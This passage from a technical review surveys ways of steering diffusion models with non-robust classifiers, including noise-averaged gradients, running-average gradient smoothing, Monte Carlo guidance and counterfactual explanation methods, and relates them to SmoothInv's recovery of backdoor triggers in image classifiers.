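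SmoothInv needed only 10 to 40 noisy copies of an image for networks that had not trained on noise. A trigger has a strong effect in the same place on most copies, so its gradient adds up quickly. The evidence for an ordinary class such as goldfinch is fainter and spread over many pixels.

#### Averaging with few samples

Gaussian averaging has nevertheless become an option in guidance software. Training-Free Guidance, which Ye and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the classifier's score f with

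E[f(x + γσ_t δ)], with δ drawn from N(0, I),

where σ_t is the diffusion model's noise level at step t and γ scales it. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) reports that using fewer samples hardly hurts performance, and infers that the benefit comes from the random movement that the noise adds and not from a precise average. That is consistent with the 2019 pictures, which were recognizable with one noisy copy per step. The crystal study left the technique out because its own procedure already repeats each step with fresh noise. *GOOD* (2025) uses the same smoothing to steer a diffusion model towards images unlike a classifier's training data, for use in teaching classifiers to detect such images.

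Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, measured how unstable an ordinary classifier's gradients are during diffusion. They trained two small networks to recognize one attribute in 64-by-64 photographs of faces, one on clean images and the other on noisy images. The clean-trained network's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noising process. Denoising the image in one step before classifying it restored most of the accuracy and made the gradients much steadier between diffusion steps, but not as steady as those of the noise-trained network.

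Vaeth and colleagues closed the remaining gap by averaging gradients over time, so that each step uses 99% of the previous running average and 1% of the new gradient. For the first half of the noising process, this matched the steadiness of the noise-trained network. Part of that steadiness comes from the averaging itself, which moves only 1% of the way towards each new gradient, so it doesn't prove that the gradient points in a better direction. They also report that the method made guidance more stable while preserving the variety and quality of the pictures.

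Another remedy is to average the classifier's output over realistic images instead of copies with Gaussian noise. Gleich and Schmidler (2026) do this in *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance*, using clean images that are plausible under the diffusion model given the current noisy one. They report accuracy gains of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 38 on ImageNet over the strongest competing method that needs no extra training. The diffusion model contributes much more to the images here than in SmoothInv, so their quality reveals less about the classifier.

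#### Editing images to explain a decision

Methods that explain a classifier by editing its input look for a small, realistic change that would flip the decision. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, pass adversarial attacks through a diffusion model, which turns them into meaningful edits without changing the classifier. This makes realistic edits possible even when the classifier's own gradients look like noise.

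*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) instead trains a second network to imitate the classifier with smoother gradients, so that the search doesn't get stuck on small local variations. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) does the same, using mixtures of images, softened labels, adversarial examples and smoother activation functions. Neither method averages over Gaussian noise. SmoothInv differentiates the suspect network itself, so whatever it finds is in that network. An imitation trained only on clean images wouldn't be taught the response to a trigger, so edits made with it could look sensible without revealing the backdoor.
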